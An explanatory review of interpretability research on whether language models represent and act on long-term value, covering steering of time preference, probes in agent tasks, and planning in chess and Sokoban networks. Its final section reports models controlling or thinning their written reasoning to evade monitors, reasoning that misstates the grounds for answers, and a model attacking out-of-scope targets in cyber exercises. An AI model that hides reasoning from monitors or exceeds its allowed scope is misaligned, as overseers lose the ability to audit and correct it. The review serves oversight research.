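A change of style could explain the whole effect that Rios-Sialer and colleagues found in open-ended writing. They gave the model 13 neutral prompts, such as a request for advice on a major organisational challenge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each response from −10 for short-term thinking to +10 for long-term thinking. At layer 22 and a strength of 50, steering towards the long term raised the average score by 2.2 points, and steering towards the short term lowered it by 4.0.

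On the organisational question, the unsteered response recommended clear communication and scored 2. The response steered towards the long term emphasised resilience and shared purpose and scored 6. The one steered towards the short term stressed urgency and deadlines and scored −3. None of these responses involved giving up a benefit now for a larger one later, so they don't show a time preference in the economic sense.

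The judge's instructions were to look for time words and structural planning, so a change of vocabulary alone could raise the score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had also written the questions and answers that produced the steering vector. The model may have learned to reproduce Claude's idea of a long-term answer, which Claude then recognised. The researchers did not check the scores against human ratings.

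The model's answers to Mráz and Shenk's money questions are much harder to explain by style, because "$500 in 365 days" sounds no more visionary than "$100 now". But the vector could still make the model favour whatever it associates with the future, without changing how it weighs the delay against the amount. Some of the questions can test for this because the later sum is no larger than the immediate one, so even a perfectly patient person would have no reason to wait. If a steered model still chose the later sum, it would have a bias towards "later" and not just more patience.

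The indifference multiplier would hardly reveal such a bias. Questions with equal sums account for only about 0.1 per cent of the range on the logarithmic scale, so the multiplier would be almost the same whether or not the model chose to wait on them. To detect the bias, researchers would have to report those questions separately.

The household prompt with a two-year deadline provides a second check, because even a perfectly patient model should take the $20,000 in six months over the $500,000 in ten years. If steering made a model that normally meets deadlines choose the $500,000, the vector must have changed more than the model's time preference.

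Researchers could also test the style explanation by building a vector from answers that differ in abstraction but not in timing. One answer might be "fix the login page by Friday" and the other "restore our users' trust by Friday". If adding this vector changed the indifference multiplier as much as Mráz and Shenk's did, abstract language would explain much of their result. Their random vectors can't rule out the style explanation, since a random direction is unlikely to correspond to any particular style.

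In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) started with the model's own choices rather than with contrasting texts. They measured how Gemma-2-9B-Instruct valued various gambles, then used regression to find a direction in its activations that matched those valuations. Researchers could study time preference the same way, by measuring a model's indifference points and looking for a direction that tracks them. All the prompts could use the same wording with different numbers, which would remove most differences in style.

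### How hard the researchers had to push

Mráz and Shenk's largest effects all came at a strength of 128, where the added vector was 36 to 63 per cent as long as the stream it changed, compared with less than 8 per cent at strengths up to 16. Each layer rescales the stream before using it, so a large added vector also makes everything else in the stream relatively smaller. Adding a vector 63 per cent as long as the stream, at right angles to it, would reduce the rest by about 15 per cent.

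The effects build up gradually as the vector is added more strongly. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, adding it at layer 19 raised the score by about 0.03 at a strength of 1, 0.29 at 10, 0.55 at 20 and 1.13 at 50. A change that appeared only at the highest strengths would look more like a side effect of disrupting the model. But the best result came at the highest strength in the main experiment, which went no higher because the model became incoherent at 60.

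Mráz and Shenk also tested steering on TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which a model plans a multi-day trip, including transport, accommodation, meals and attractions. They used 180 requests and measured the share of common-sense checks that the plans passed. Moderate steering towards the long term at layer 40 improved this share, while steering towards the short term reduced it. Steering at +128, which had lowered the indifference multiplier to 1.12 at the same layer, made the plans worse. Mráz and Shenk suggest that the model was starting to lose coherence.

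The improvement at moderate strengths is weak evidence of longer-term planning, because writing a travel plan doesn't require the model to give up anything now for a later benefit. Steering might have just made the answers more thorough, and Mráz and Shenk don't know which checks improved. They also report no random-vector control for this task, so it's unclear whether other small disturbances would help too.

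Neither group has shown that steering leaves unrelated abilities intact. Rios-Sialer and colleagues suggest that their vector should not affect how the model tracks mistakes in a calculation, because the probes for time and for mistakes use directions at right angles. Yet at layer 20, one of the best layers for steering, their probe for time could also predict whether a calculation contained a mistake with 65 per cent accuracy, somewhat better than chance. They would need to steer the model during calculations to see whether it misses more mistakes.

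### Patience and risk

Pushing a model along a vector for risk can change its apparent time preference. In *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs*, Leng and Nguyen (2025) used prompts that elicit cautious or risk-seeking answers to find a "risk axis" in several models. Pushing a model towards risk-seeking lowered its discount rate, and pushing it towards caution raised it. These changes had only a weak effect on how models divided money between themselves and someone else, so the axis doesn't control every kind of preference.

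Leng and Nguyen note that people show the opposite pattern, with more cautious people tending to be more patient. The models' pattern makes sense if they treat a delayed payment as one that might never arrive, because a less risk-averse model would then be more willing to wait. Researchers could test this by telling the models that both payments are guaranteed. If risk steering still changed the discount rate, uncertainty about the later payment would be a less likely explanation.

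Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with a repeated-decision task in *What Do LLMs Want?* (2026), a Federal Reserve working paper. A model plays an unemployed worker who receives a job offer every day. If the worker accepts, the job pays the same wage for life. If not, the worker collects unemployment benefit and gets another offer the next day. The worker also has a fixed chance of dying each day. More patient workers hold out for higher wages, so the researchers can infer a model's discount factor from the lowest wage it accepts.

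For example, suppose the benefit is $50 a day, offers of $100 and $200 are equally likely, and nobody dies. A worker with discount factor γ who gets an offer of $100 compares:

accept: 100/(1 − γ)

wait one day: 50 + γ × 150/(1 − γ)

Accepting is better when γ is below 0.5. A worker with a higher γ turns down the $100 and waits for $200.

Cook and colleagues tested eight open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. The average daily discount factors were mostly between 0.2 and 0.8. Even at 0.8, a dollar received in a week is worth only 21 cents today. Questionnaire results for other models suggest far more patience. The estimates for the same model also varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3.

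These figures may reflect poor planning more than impatience. A model that doesn't work out the value of waiting for a better offer will accept low wages however patient it is. A higher chance of dying should also make a worker settle for less, but for seven of the eight models, a typical change in this chance moved the lowest acceptable wage by less than $2, from around $200.

The researchers then made steering vectors, which they call control vectors, from pairs of prompts that differed in a few words. They used one set of pairs about patience and another about tolerance for risk. In the example they publish, the risk vector could move Phi 4's discount factor across a wide range, up to about 0.85, but had no effect on Gemma 3 at any strength. Overall, they found no material difference in effectiveness between the patience and risk vectors, so the change in wages accepted is not enough to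 tell which vector caused it.

Steering worked more reliably when Cook and colleagues asked models to divide a sum of money once. They suspect that some preferences are spread too widely through a model for one vector to capture. The job search also requires more calculation than dividing money once. If a model never calculates the value of waiting, a vector could change its patience without changing its answers.

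### Would an instruction do the same?

Mráz and Shenk did not compare their vector with a prompt that tells the model to think about the long term, which they list as a limitation. Such a prompt might lower the indifference multiplier just as much, with less risk of making the model incoherent. Rios-Sialer and colleagues acknowledge in their survey of earlier work that prompting still beats steering on many benchmarks.

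Cook and colleagues' results suggest that the effect of a prompt would depend on its form. Giving models detailed personalities made almost no difference to their behaviour in the job search, but presenting the problem as a job search instead of the sale of a financial asset raised the estimated discount factor by 0.46 for Mistral Small 3.1 and lowered it by 0.38 for Phi 4. These changes are large compared with the range of 0.2 to 0.8 across models, and they required no access to the models' internals.

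To make a fair comparison, researchers could give the same money questions to an unsteered model with several different instructions, then choose an instruction that moves the multiplier as far as the vector does. They could then check which one does more damage to arithmetic, factual accuracy and respect for deadlines. They should also look at individual questions, because *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* found that a vector's effect can vary widely between prompts even when the average looks good. Even with an average multiplier of 1.12, steering could have made the model less patient on some questions.

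The two studies of Qwen3 do not independently confirm each other. Justin Shenk is an author of both, and Avigya Paudel, who co-wrote the study of the 4-billion-parameter model, helped prepare the data for the 32-billion one. Both studies used vectors built from the same kind of question, so an association between long-term answers and strategic language could affect both in the same way. Cook and colleagues worked separately on other families of models, and their vectors changed the apparent patience of some models but not others.

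## Do agents that act over many steps represent long-term value, and do they use it?

By probing a language model's activations, researchers can often tell which of its possible actions will turn out better, so models seem to hold some information about long-term value. Yet the same models often take the worse action. Researchers don't yet know whether the models compute the value but fail to act on it, or whether the probes compute part of that value themselves.

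Asking an agent to choose between two payments can't show whether it represents and uses long-term value over many steps, because the question states the consequences. An agent that repairs code has to predict the consequences of each repair itself. It might be patient with money and still apply a quick patch because it doesn't predict that the patch will make the next four steps harder.

To choose the rebuild for the right reason, an agent needs look-ahead and value estimation. Look-ahead means representing later steps, such as the next change to the messy module. Value estimation means representing how good the outcome will be, such as 16 points for the rebuild and 13 for the patch. An agent can have one without the other. A chess player can know that losing a queen for nothing is bad without imagining the moves that follow, and a beginner may foresee the next few moves without knowing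 which side they favour.

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, give a theoretical reason to expect value estimates in a capable model. They define the value of a half-finished answer as the chance that the model will go on to get it right. In an idealised form of reinforcement learning, the best policy for choosing between actions a and b satisfies

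log P(a) − log P(b) = (value of a − value of b) / τ

where P is the probability of taking an action and τ sets how random the agent is. A model with the right probabilities therefore contains the differences in value, at least implicitly. Xu and colleagues offer this as motivation and not as proof. In this ideal case the better action is also always the more probable one, so the argument doesn't tell us what to expect inside an agent that often chooses badly.

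### Agents in a maze and a web shop

Luo and colleagues looked for value estimates in three open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-OSS-20B, while they acted as agents in two tasks.

In Grid, the agent has 24 steps to reach a goal on a 5-by-5 map. It sees only the four neighbouring cells, but the prompt lists every free cell and obstacle it has found so far. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached the goal on 13 per cent of 1,400 maps, GPT-OSS-20B on 55 per cent and the larger Qwen model on 58 per cent. In many runs, including 81 per cent of the smaller Qwen model's, the agent got into loops, alternating between the same two moves.

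In WebShop, the agent searches a simulated shop and buys a product that matches an instruction, such as a streaming media player under $340. It has up to 15 steps and gets a reward between 0 and 1 at the end. The smaller Qwen model had the highest average reward, 0.51, partly because the other models often ran out of steps without buying anything.

The researchers had to define value separately for each task. In Grid, a move is worth more if fewer steps remain after it on the shortest route to the goal, assuming unseen cells are free. They trained a linear probe to predict this value for all four moves from the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, before the model wrote anything. WebShop has no formula for value, so for each product the agent was likely to click, they let the model continue from that click 40 times and averaged the final rewards. They then trained a probe to predict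 which of two products had the higher average, using the activations at the products' names.

The table compares the probe with the agent at the same decisions.

| Task and model | Both right | Only the agent right | Only the probe right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5-7B | 39.6% | 1.8% | 58.3% | 0.3% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 62.2% | 0.1% | 37.5% | 0.2% |
| Grid, Qwen2.5-32B | 64.0% | 0.2% | 34.2% | 1.6% |
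| WebShop, Qwen2.5-7B | 40.4% | 8.3% | 43.9% | 7.4% |
| WebShop, GPT-OSS-20B | 42.5% | 12.7% | 39.8% | 5.0% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-32B | 40.4% | 9.5% | 39.8% | 10.3% |

Luo and colleagues call this gap "value-policy dissociation". Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 had a similar gap in the deadline test, where its activations put the deadlines in order but its choices followed the order of the list.

In Grid, the probe was right at least 97.9 per cent of the time, so the "only the probe right" column nearly equals the agent's error rate. Any near-perfect source of answers would produce this pattern, including a short program that searches the map in the prompt for the shortest route. The importance of the result therefore depends on how much of the calculation the model has done before the probe reads its activations.

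The model probably does some of the distance calculation itself. The probe also ranked the moves correctly when a known obstacle forced a detour, where straight-line distance gives the wrong answer. Another probe recovered the remaining distance from every cell on the map, including cells behind obstacles. A weighted sum can't easily calculate a route around a wall from a plain list of cells, so the network must have processed the map in some way. But the researchers trained the probe on the correct distances, and the agent was not trained on them. The probe may therefore combine information about walls and directions that the agent represents but never combines. To test how much the probe can calculate alone, the researchers could train it on the activations of an untrained copy of the network, as Zhu and colleagues did with Arithmetic-GPT.

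Some errors may also count more than once. The example prompts for Grid list the known cells but not the agent's earlier moves. An agent that returns to a cell without learning anything new may therefore see the same prompt and make the same mistake again, up to the 24-step limit. Counting each distinct prompt once would show how many separate mistakes the agent made.

The first objection applies less to the WebShop result, because the prompt doesn't contain the answer. The probe was right 80 to 84 per cent of the time and the agent 49 to 55 per cent, which is about chance for a choice between two products. The researchers deliberately made the choices hard by comparing only products that the model often clicked. A product's value also depends on what the agent does next. A perfect match has a low value if the agent tends to keep browsing after clicking it, so the probe may partly detect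 which products lead the agent to buy.

### Trying to make the agent use the value

If the agent acts on the signal the probe reads, changing that signal should change its choice. Luo and colleagues first added the probe's direction to the activations, just strongly enough to change the decoded values by a chosen amount. This had little effect on the agent's preferences at any layer. A stronger version worked at some layers, but not consistently across tasks.

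A probe's direction can be a poor choice for steering even when the probe is accurate. Suppose one number in the activations, x, equals the value of a move plus some irrelevant quantity, and another number, y, equals the irrelevant quantity alone. The best probe computes x − y. When the value rises in normal use, only x changes. Steering along the probe's direction raises x and lowers y, a combination the rest of the network may never have received.

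The researchers therefore developed another method, Natural Value Transport. For Grid, they wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in whether one cell was free or blocked. They then fitted a linear map from the changes in decoded values within each pair to the changes in activations. To promote a move, they used this map to find the activation change that normally accompanies a higher value for that move, and added it to the residual stream. For WebShop, they fitted the map to differences between pairs of products.

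This method shifted preferences towards the better action more consistently, especially in later layers. Changes of the same size in random directions did not, nor did versions of the method that scrambled the link between values and activations, so the direction of the change matters as well as its size.

Luo and colleagues then used the probe and the new method together while the agent was working. Whenever the probe favoured a different action from the agent's, they steered the agent towards that action.

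| Task and model | Runs | Result without steering | Result with steering | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 14% reached the goal | 30% | 24.2% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 100 | 58% | 64% | 16.9% |
| Grid, Qwen2.5-32B | 100 | 59% | 68% | 37.3% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-7B | 671 | 0.473 average reward | 0.501 | 42.3% |
| WebShop, GPT-OSS-20B | 503 | 0.417 | 0.458 | 16.5% |
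| WebShop, Qwen2.5-32B | 454 | 0.358 | 0.452 | 55.1% |

All six results improved, which would be unlikely if steering did nothing. The two larger models improved by only 6 and 9 maps out of 100 in Grid, so the size of those gains is uncertain. In Grid, the researchers also replaced moves into known obstacles or off the map with the best-scoring valid move. If the unsteered agents didn't receive this correction, it could account for part of the gain.

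The Grid results have another possible explanation. The researchers learned their activation changes from prompts that add or remove an obstacle, and they acknowledge that such a prompt may change more in the model than its value estimate. The edit might therefore make the agent represent a wall in one direction, which it would then avoid as it normally does. Its moves would improve, but this wouldn't show that it uses its value estimate to choose them.

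The paper's title, *Represented but Not Used*, claims more than these experiments establish. "Represented" is fair if it means that a linear probe can recover the value. To show "not used", the researchers would have to remove the signal and find that the agent chooses no worse, but they only tested whether strengthening it helps. The agents in Grid also chose the best of up to four moves 41 to 64 per cent of the time, so information about the route somehow affects their behaviour. The text's conclusion that agents don't use value reliably fits the results better.

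### The value of the next word

A model that reasons in writing also acts over many steps, since each word it writes affects the rest of its reasoning. In *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether activations reveal which next word is more likely to lead to a correct answer.

The researchers took 500 maths problems that Qwen3-1.7B solved in some attempts but not others. For each problem, they stopped the model partway through its reasoning, usually at one of the 5 per cent of positions where it was least certain what to write next. They listed every token with at least a 1 per cent chance of coming next and had the model continue 128 times from each. A token's value is the share of its 128 continuations that reached the right answer.

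A probe on the output of one MLP block picked the better of two tokens about 58.7 per cent of the time, where chance is 50 per cent. The model's own probabilities scored 50.9 per cent, and a probe given only the token, without its context, scored 52.2 per cent. The researchers chose the best of hundreds of combinations of layer and probe size using the same scores they report, so 58.7 per cent is probably a little too high.

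The measured values are also noisy. If five tokens all had a true success rate of 50 per cent, the best and worst would still differ by about 10 points on average in samples of 128. The average gap in the data was 7.3 points. Yang and colleagues scored only pairs that differed by at least 8 points to reduce this problem, but some of those differences will still be due to chance. The noise also limits how well any probe can do, so the activations may contain more information than the score suggests.

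A test on 100 new problems avoids the selection problem. The researchers used the probe to choose the next token at up to 64 uncertain positions per solution. The model reached the right answer 54.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50.2 per cent without intervention, a gain of 4.3 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.6 to 8.3). Choosing at random among the plausible tokens gave a gain of 1.6 points, so the probe beat random choice by only 2.7 points.

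Yang and colleagues took the activations for their main probe after adding the candidate token to the text, so the signal appeared too late to help the model choose that token. The model could use the signal only by trying out several tokens, comparing them and going back. Ordinary text generation doesn't do this, so in this case the model can represent a value without using it.

### Before and after reasoning

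Written reasoning gives an agent time to use what it knows when choosing, and it also changes what researchers can read from the agent's activations. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B on larger maps, from 7-by-7 to 15-by-15, with every wall visible from the start. The agent reasoned in writing before each move.

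The researchers trained a small network to predict the agent's next ten moves from its activations. The network predicted all ten at once, so it couldn't use its prediction of one move to help predict the next. They ran it on activations from just before and just after the reasoning.

The next move could be predicted with 41.5 per cent accuracy before reasoning and 66.5 per cent after. For routes of five or more moves, activations from before the reasoning gave better predictions, although the network got all of the first five moves right only 7.3 per cent of the time. The accuracy of a probe for the contents of each cell also fell after reasoning, from 75 to 60 per cent. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activations from the wider map towards the next move.

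Because of this pattern, someone who monitors an agent's activations just before it acts may learn its next move but little about where it is heading. The evidence for the longer routes is limited, however. The 7.3 per cent figure represents about 22 of the 300 test runs. Random guessing would get five moves right only 0.1 per cent of the time, but this is a very weak baseline because routes often go several cells in the same direction. A program that knew only the direction of the goal would do much better.

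The decoded route may also not be a plan that the agent keeps from one move to the next. The agent reasons afresh before each move, so the ten moves come from ten separate decisions. Activations at the start could predict those decisions because the map and goal stay the same, even if the agent never represents the whole route.

An agent may also make a bad move by acting sensibly on an inaccurate picture of its surroundings. In Arghal and colleagues' study, an average of 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real map were right on the map decoded from the agent's activations. This explanation is less likely for Luo and colleagues' agents, because a probe recovered their small maps with 96 to 98 per cent of the cells correct.

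The researchers also copied activations between prompts with different agent or goal positions. Copying a single layer at the tokens where they had decoded the plans did not change the agent's moves. The moves changed only when they copied every layer at once, either at the tokens that describe the map or at the token just before the move. So researchers may be able to decode a route from activations that do not control it.

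### Look-ahead in text

Rhyming verse is a convenient test of look-ahead because the first line restricts how the second can end. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) gave 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families the first line of a couplet, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright". They then trained probes to predict the last word of the second line before the model had written any of that line.

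In the largest model of each family, the probes worked well at the break between the two lines. Ma and Rui then tested whether the models used this information by replacing the activations at the line break with those from a couplet that had a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, replacing them at the best layer produced the new rhyme 63 per cent of the time. They traced most of this effect to five attention heads, which carry information from the rhyme word to the line break. In every other model, including all sizes of Qwen3, the same replacement had almost no effect.

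Those models still used the rhyme. Replacing the activations at the rhyme word in every layer changed the rhyme 76 per cent of the time in Qwen3-32B and 75 per cent in Llama-3.1-70B. The models apparently retrieved the information from the rhyme word when they needed it, not from the copy at the line break. Information can therefore be decodable in one place but unused there, even if the model uses the same information from another place. Luo and colleagues' value signal could likewise be a by-product that the model doesn't use where it was decoded.

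The Gemma result comes from only five pairs of couplets, and its 95 per cent interval runs from 48 to 78 per cent. But the difference from the other models is very large, and steering vectors gave the same result.

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter definition of planning towards a later word. Some internal feature must promote that word before the model writes it. Suppressing the feature must also change the next word, change at least one word in between, and remove the later word from the text. If suppressing the feature has an effect only just before the later word, the paper calls the behaviour improvisation.

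Earlier research found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", prepared the rhymes "rabbit" and "habit" before it wrote the next line. Given the same line, the much smaller Gemma-2-2B wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but Nainani and colleagues found no planning. Features for "habit" affected the output only when the model was about to write the word, so a model can produce a rhyme without preparing it in advance.

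Gemma-2-2B planned in some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which Python selects with the number 1. While the model was writing the comma that leads to this instruction, a feature was already promoting the "1". When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket and the program failed its tests. In other tasks the model improvised, and it sometimes switched between planning and improvising from one token to the next.

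How far a model looks ahead seems to depend on what its task requires. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, trained small transformers on an artificial grammar and on finding paths through networks of numbered points. They measured how much information the activations from reading the prompt carried about the model's internal state at each later token. On the grammar task, this information fell to about a fifth of its initial level within ten tokens. On the path-finding task it stayed high, and in the short version it was greater for the second point along the path than for the first, which may mean the model worked backwards from the goal.

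Each path-finding problem had two correct paths and one decoy. When the model solved a short problem, its activations contained about 7.6 times as much information about the correct path it didn't take as about the decoy. On long problems the ratio was only 1.45. This goes a little beyond look-ahead, because distinguishing a path that reaches the goal from one that doesn't is a simple form of value estimation. But the method measures only how closely the activations and the paths are related, so it can't show that the model compared the paths before choosing one.

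These studies make it plausible that a model could represent the later consequences of an action, but they don't show how much weight it gives them.

### Planning in chess and Sokoban networks

The evidence is stronger in networks trained to play games. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the part of the chess program Leela that proposes a move from a single look at the board, without searching through possible continuations. They used puzzles with one clearly best line of play and found three kinds of evidence that the network represents later moves:

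- Altering the activations at the square where the player's next move but one would land had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of move now.
- Blocking one link in an attention head, which passes information back from that later square, also had a large effect.
- A probe could predict the later move from the network's activations.

Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether Leela compares several lines of play, and they warn against drawing immediate conclusions about language models. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later reported that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line. How far ahead it looks depends heavily on the position.

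In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. A careless early push can permanently trap a box against a wall and make the puzzle impossible to solve. The researchers count an agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and uses them to guide its actions.

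The researchers trained small probes to read whether the agent would later step onto each square or push a box off it, and in which direction. These probes did far better than probes given only the board. When drawn on the board, their predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In some examples, the agent started with an obvious route, dropped it when it turned out to be blocked and built a longer one. The researchers could also steer the agent into carrying out a different plan by altering the one inside the network. These results cover all three parts of their definition, although the evidence that the agent evaluates its plans consists mainly of examples.

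Planning is easier to study in these games than in language-model agents. The goal is fixed, and a computer can work out the best move, so researchers know what a correct value would be. The whole situation is visible on the board, and researchers can change one piece without changing anything else. In both networks, each square also has its own place in the activations, so researchers know where to look for a plan involving that square. A language-model agent may have a vague goal, no correct answer to compare with, and a plan that is spread over thousands of words or kept in its notes.

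Finding look-ahead in a network doesn't guarantee that the look-ahead determines its move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) converted the activations at each layer of the chess network Leela into a choice of move. In 8,648 puzzles, a middle layer chose the right move but the final output was wrong. The look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had found was still working in these positions. Most of the correct moves were aggressive, and 87 per cent of the puzzles involved a sacrifice, but the network usually played a quiet move instead.

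Leela also has a separate output that estimates the chance of winning. In 97 per cent of these puzzles, this output rated the position after the correct move higher than the one after the move the network chose. This resembles Luo and colleagues' finding, with the advantage that the value estimate comes from the network's own training and not from a probe. However, Leela computes these ratings from the board as it stands after each move. As with Yang and colleagues' tokens, the better estimate may not have been available when the network chose its move.

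Sandmann and colleagues found that the network's late layers increasingly favoured safe play. When they steered the network against this tendency, it solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles it had got wrong. A learned preference for safe play seems to override solutions that the network has already found. But most of the solutions were checks or captures, so steering towards aggression could have produced some of them without look-ahead. Positions where the best move is quiet would test this, because steering should do little harm there if look-ahead still guides the choice.

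### Why a value might go unused

Habit could also explain some of the language models' mistakes. One of Arghal and colleagues' mazes contained a key but no door. GPT-OSS-20B still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. The researchers suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. In Luo and colleagues' Grid, the competing habit might be to head straight for the goal, which would send an agent back towards a wall it has just walked around.

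The studies suggest at least two other explanations. The probe might calculate the value by combining facts that the agent never combines, so the agent itself never has that value to use. Or the agent might compute the value too late, or in a part of the network that doesn't affect which move it selects. Some apparent mistakes could also be sensible. An agent that expects unseen cells to be blocked has reason to avoid a route that looks short only because it is unexplored.

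An experiment in Grid could separate these explanations. The agent would see the whole map, so unseen cells could not cause disagreement. The researchers would learn their activation changes by moving the goal instead of adding walls. If those changes also improved the agent's moves around walls, they would be more likely to carry a general value than information about obstacles. The researchers could then make three changes to the network at decisions that require a detour.

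| Explanation | Erasing the value signal where the agent chose well | Adding the signal several layers earlier | Suppressing the habit of heading straight for the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the probe computes the value | No effect | No effect | Different moves, but no better |
| The value arrives too late | No effect | Better moves | Different moves, but no better |
| A habit outweighs the value | Worse moves | Some improvement | Better moves |

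Erasing the signal is the most important of these tests because only it examines the agent's good decisions. If the agent still found its way around walls without the signal, it must have been using something else all along. As a control, the researchers would also have to erase an unrelated signal of the same size.

The maze in its present form can't reveal time preference. The shortest route is best however patient the agent is, so an agent can rank every move correctly without trading the present against the future. Researchers could add that tradeoff by ending a run when the agent collects either a reward of 3 points two steps away or a reward of 5 points eight steps away. An agent that discounts each step by a factor γ should choose the larger reward only if γ is above about 0.92. Researchers could then vary the distances and rewards, find the point at which the agent switches, and check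 whether the signal inside the network switches at the same point.

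## Can a deployed agent's handling of the future be inspected?

Someone who runs an open model as an agent can record what it reads, writes and computes, but has no tested way to infer its time preference from those records. Rios-Sialer and colleagues studied single prompts and list conversations and agents among the settings that still need work. A company that rents a closed model can usually see only the agent's actions and whatever part of its reasoning the developer shows.

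### Written reasoning that argues for the other option

The reasoning a model writes before it answers is the easiest thing to inspect, but in the Qwen3 experiments it was sometimes a poor guide to the model's choice. Playing a heroin user in treatment, Qwen3-4B had to choose between $14 today and $280 in 19 days. It wrote that it would prefer the $14 because it could use the money for immediate needs, but then it answered "later", which meant the $280.

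On another item, the model could take $47 today or a larger sum in 160 days. When the larger sum was $924, it wrote an argument for taking the money today and did so. At $925 it wrote almost the same argument but chose to wait, so nothing in the text explains the switch. The switch implies a discount rate of (925/47 − 1)/160, or about 0.117, which is also the median Rios-Sialer and colleagues report for Qwen3-4B in this role with written reasoning. Only three of the 27 items had a switch, so the median is the rate from a single item, apparently this one.

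As in the default role, reasoning affected the two sizes of Qwen3 in opposite ways. It cut Qwen3-4B's switches from 24 to 3 and raised Qwen3-8B's from 9 to 13. The smaller model mostly repeated a stock sentence in favour of the money today. The larger one compared the options more often, though not always sensibly. For example, it chose $69 today over $1,380 in 91 days, and its reasons included both buying drugs and avoiding relapse. Asking a model for its reasons can therefore change the preference those reasons are meant to reveal.

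These explanations were only a few sentences long, and both models are small. A model trained to reason at length may depend more on what it writes, at least for problems it can't solve in one step.

### What developers report about newer models

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It concludes that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its written reasoning, or chain of thought.

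OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of whether a second model, the monitor, could work out what Astra had done when given Astra's reasoning, its actions or both. With the reasoning alone, the monitor did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because Astra wrote less and sometimes almost nothing. The monitor generally did worse on Astra with both too, but it did better on Astra than on Sol with the actions alone.

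In a test built on health questions, a controlled change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but Astra justified them on other grounds in its reasoning. A time preference could similarly stay hidden if an agent put off a repair because the benefit was years away but wrote that it was waiting for better weather.

OpenAI also told models to control their reasoning, for example by avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra succeeded 60.9 per cent of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1 per cent and GPT-5.5 1.7 per cent. These results show that the models can sometimes do this when told to, but not that they tend to do it unprompted. Most of OpenAI's evidence that Astra can evade monitors also comes from tests that instructed it to do so. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a similar ability and treats it as weak evidence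 that the model may be harder to monitor.

OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide necessary reasoning inside unrelated text. A LessWrong commentary, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls the claim that Astra can't do this unjustified. But Astra may not need to hide a time preference this way, because it can do much more than earlier models with no written reasoning at all. OpenAI cites testing by the UK's AI Security Institute which suggests that the length of task it can manage without written reasoning has grown about tenfold. Astra can probably weigh a repair against later damage without writing anything down.

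Future designs could leave even less of a model's reasoning readable. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026), Astra uses looped transformers, which run the text through the same layers repeatedly before producing a word. Several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until no reasoning step is readable. OpenAI is "quite confident" that changes in architecture don't explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning.

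Searching an agent's reasoning for key terms can be misleading, even when the reasoning is honest and readable. The AI Security Institute put Astra through simulated cybersecurity exercises and examined the runs most likely to go wrong. In every one of those runs, Astra considered in writing which targets were in scope, yet it still often attacked targets that weren't. An agent may similarly mention long-term consequences but give them little weight.

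### A signal that changes during a conversation

A probe on the activations doesn't depend on what the model writes, but it works only if the activations keep the same meaning. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this for factual claims in Gemma 3 27B. The researchers found a direction that separated true from false answers to yes/no questions. To make it robust, they included prompts that told the model to answer everything with the opposite of the truth.

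They then replayed conversations in which a model came to describe itself as conscious, or as a god. By the end, the probe rated false answers on those subjects as more factual than true ones, while its ratings of basic science answers hardly moved. Scripts written by other models had the same effect. When the model played both sides of an argument, the readings switched with the role. The effect was much weaker for stories that were clearly fiction, and in the smallest Gemma model. Steering in the same direction sometimes had opposite effects at different points in a conversation.

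None of this concerned time preference, but it affects how an operator should check a probe. She might test it every week with a standard question about $50 today and $100 in 90 days. If time preference drifts as factuality did, the probe's reading could look normal on that question but be reversed on questions about the roof, which the agent has discussed for months, so her check questions have to be about the job itself.

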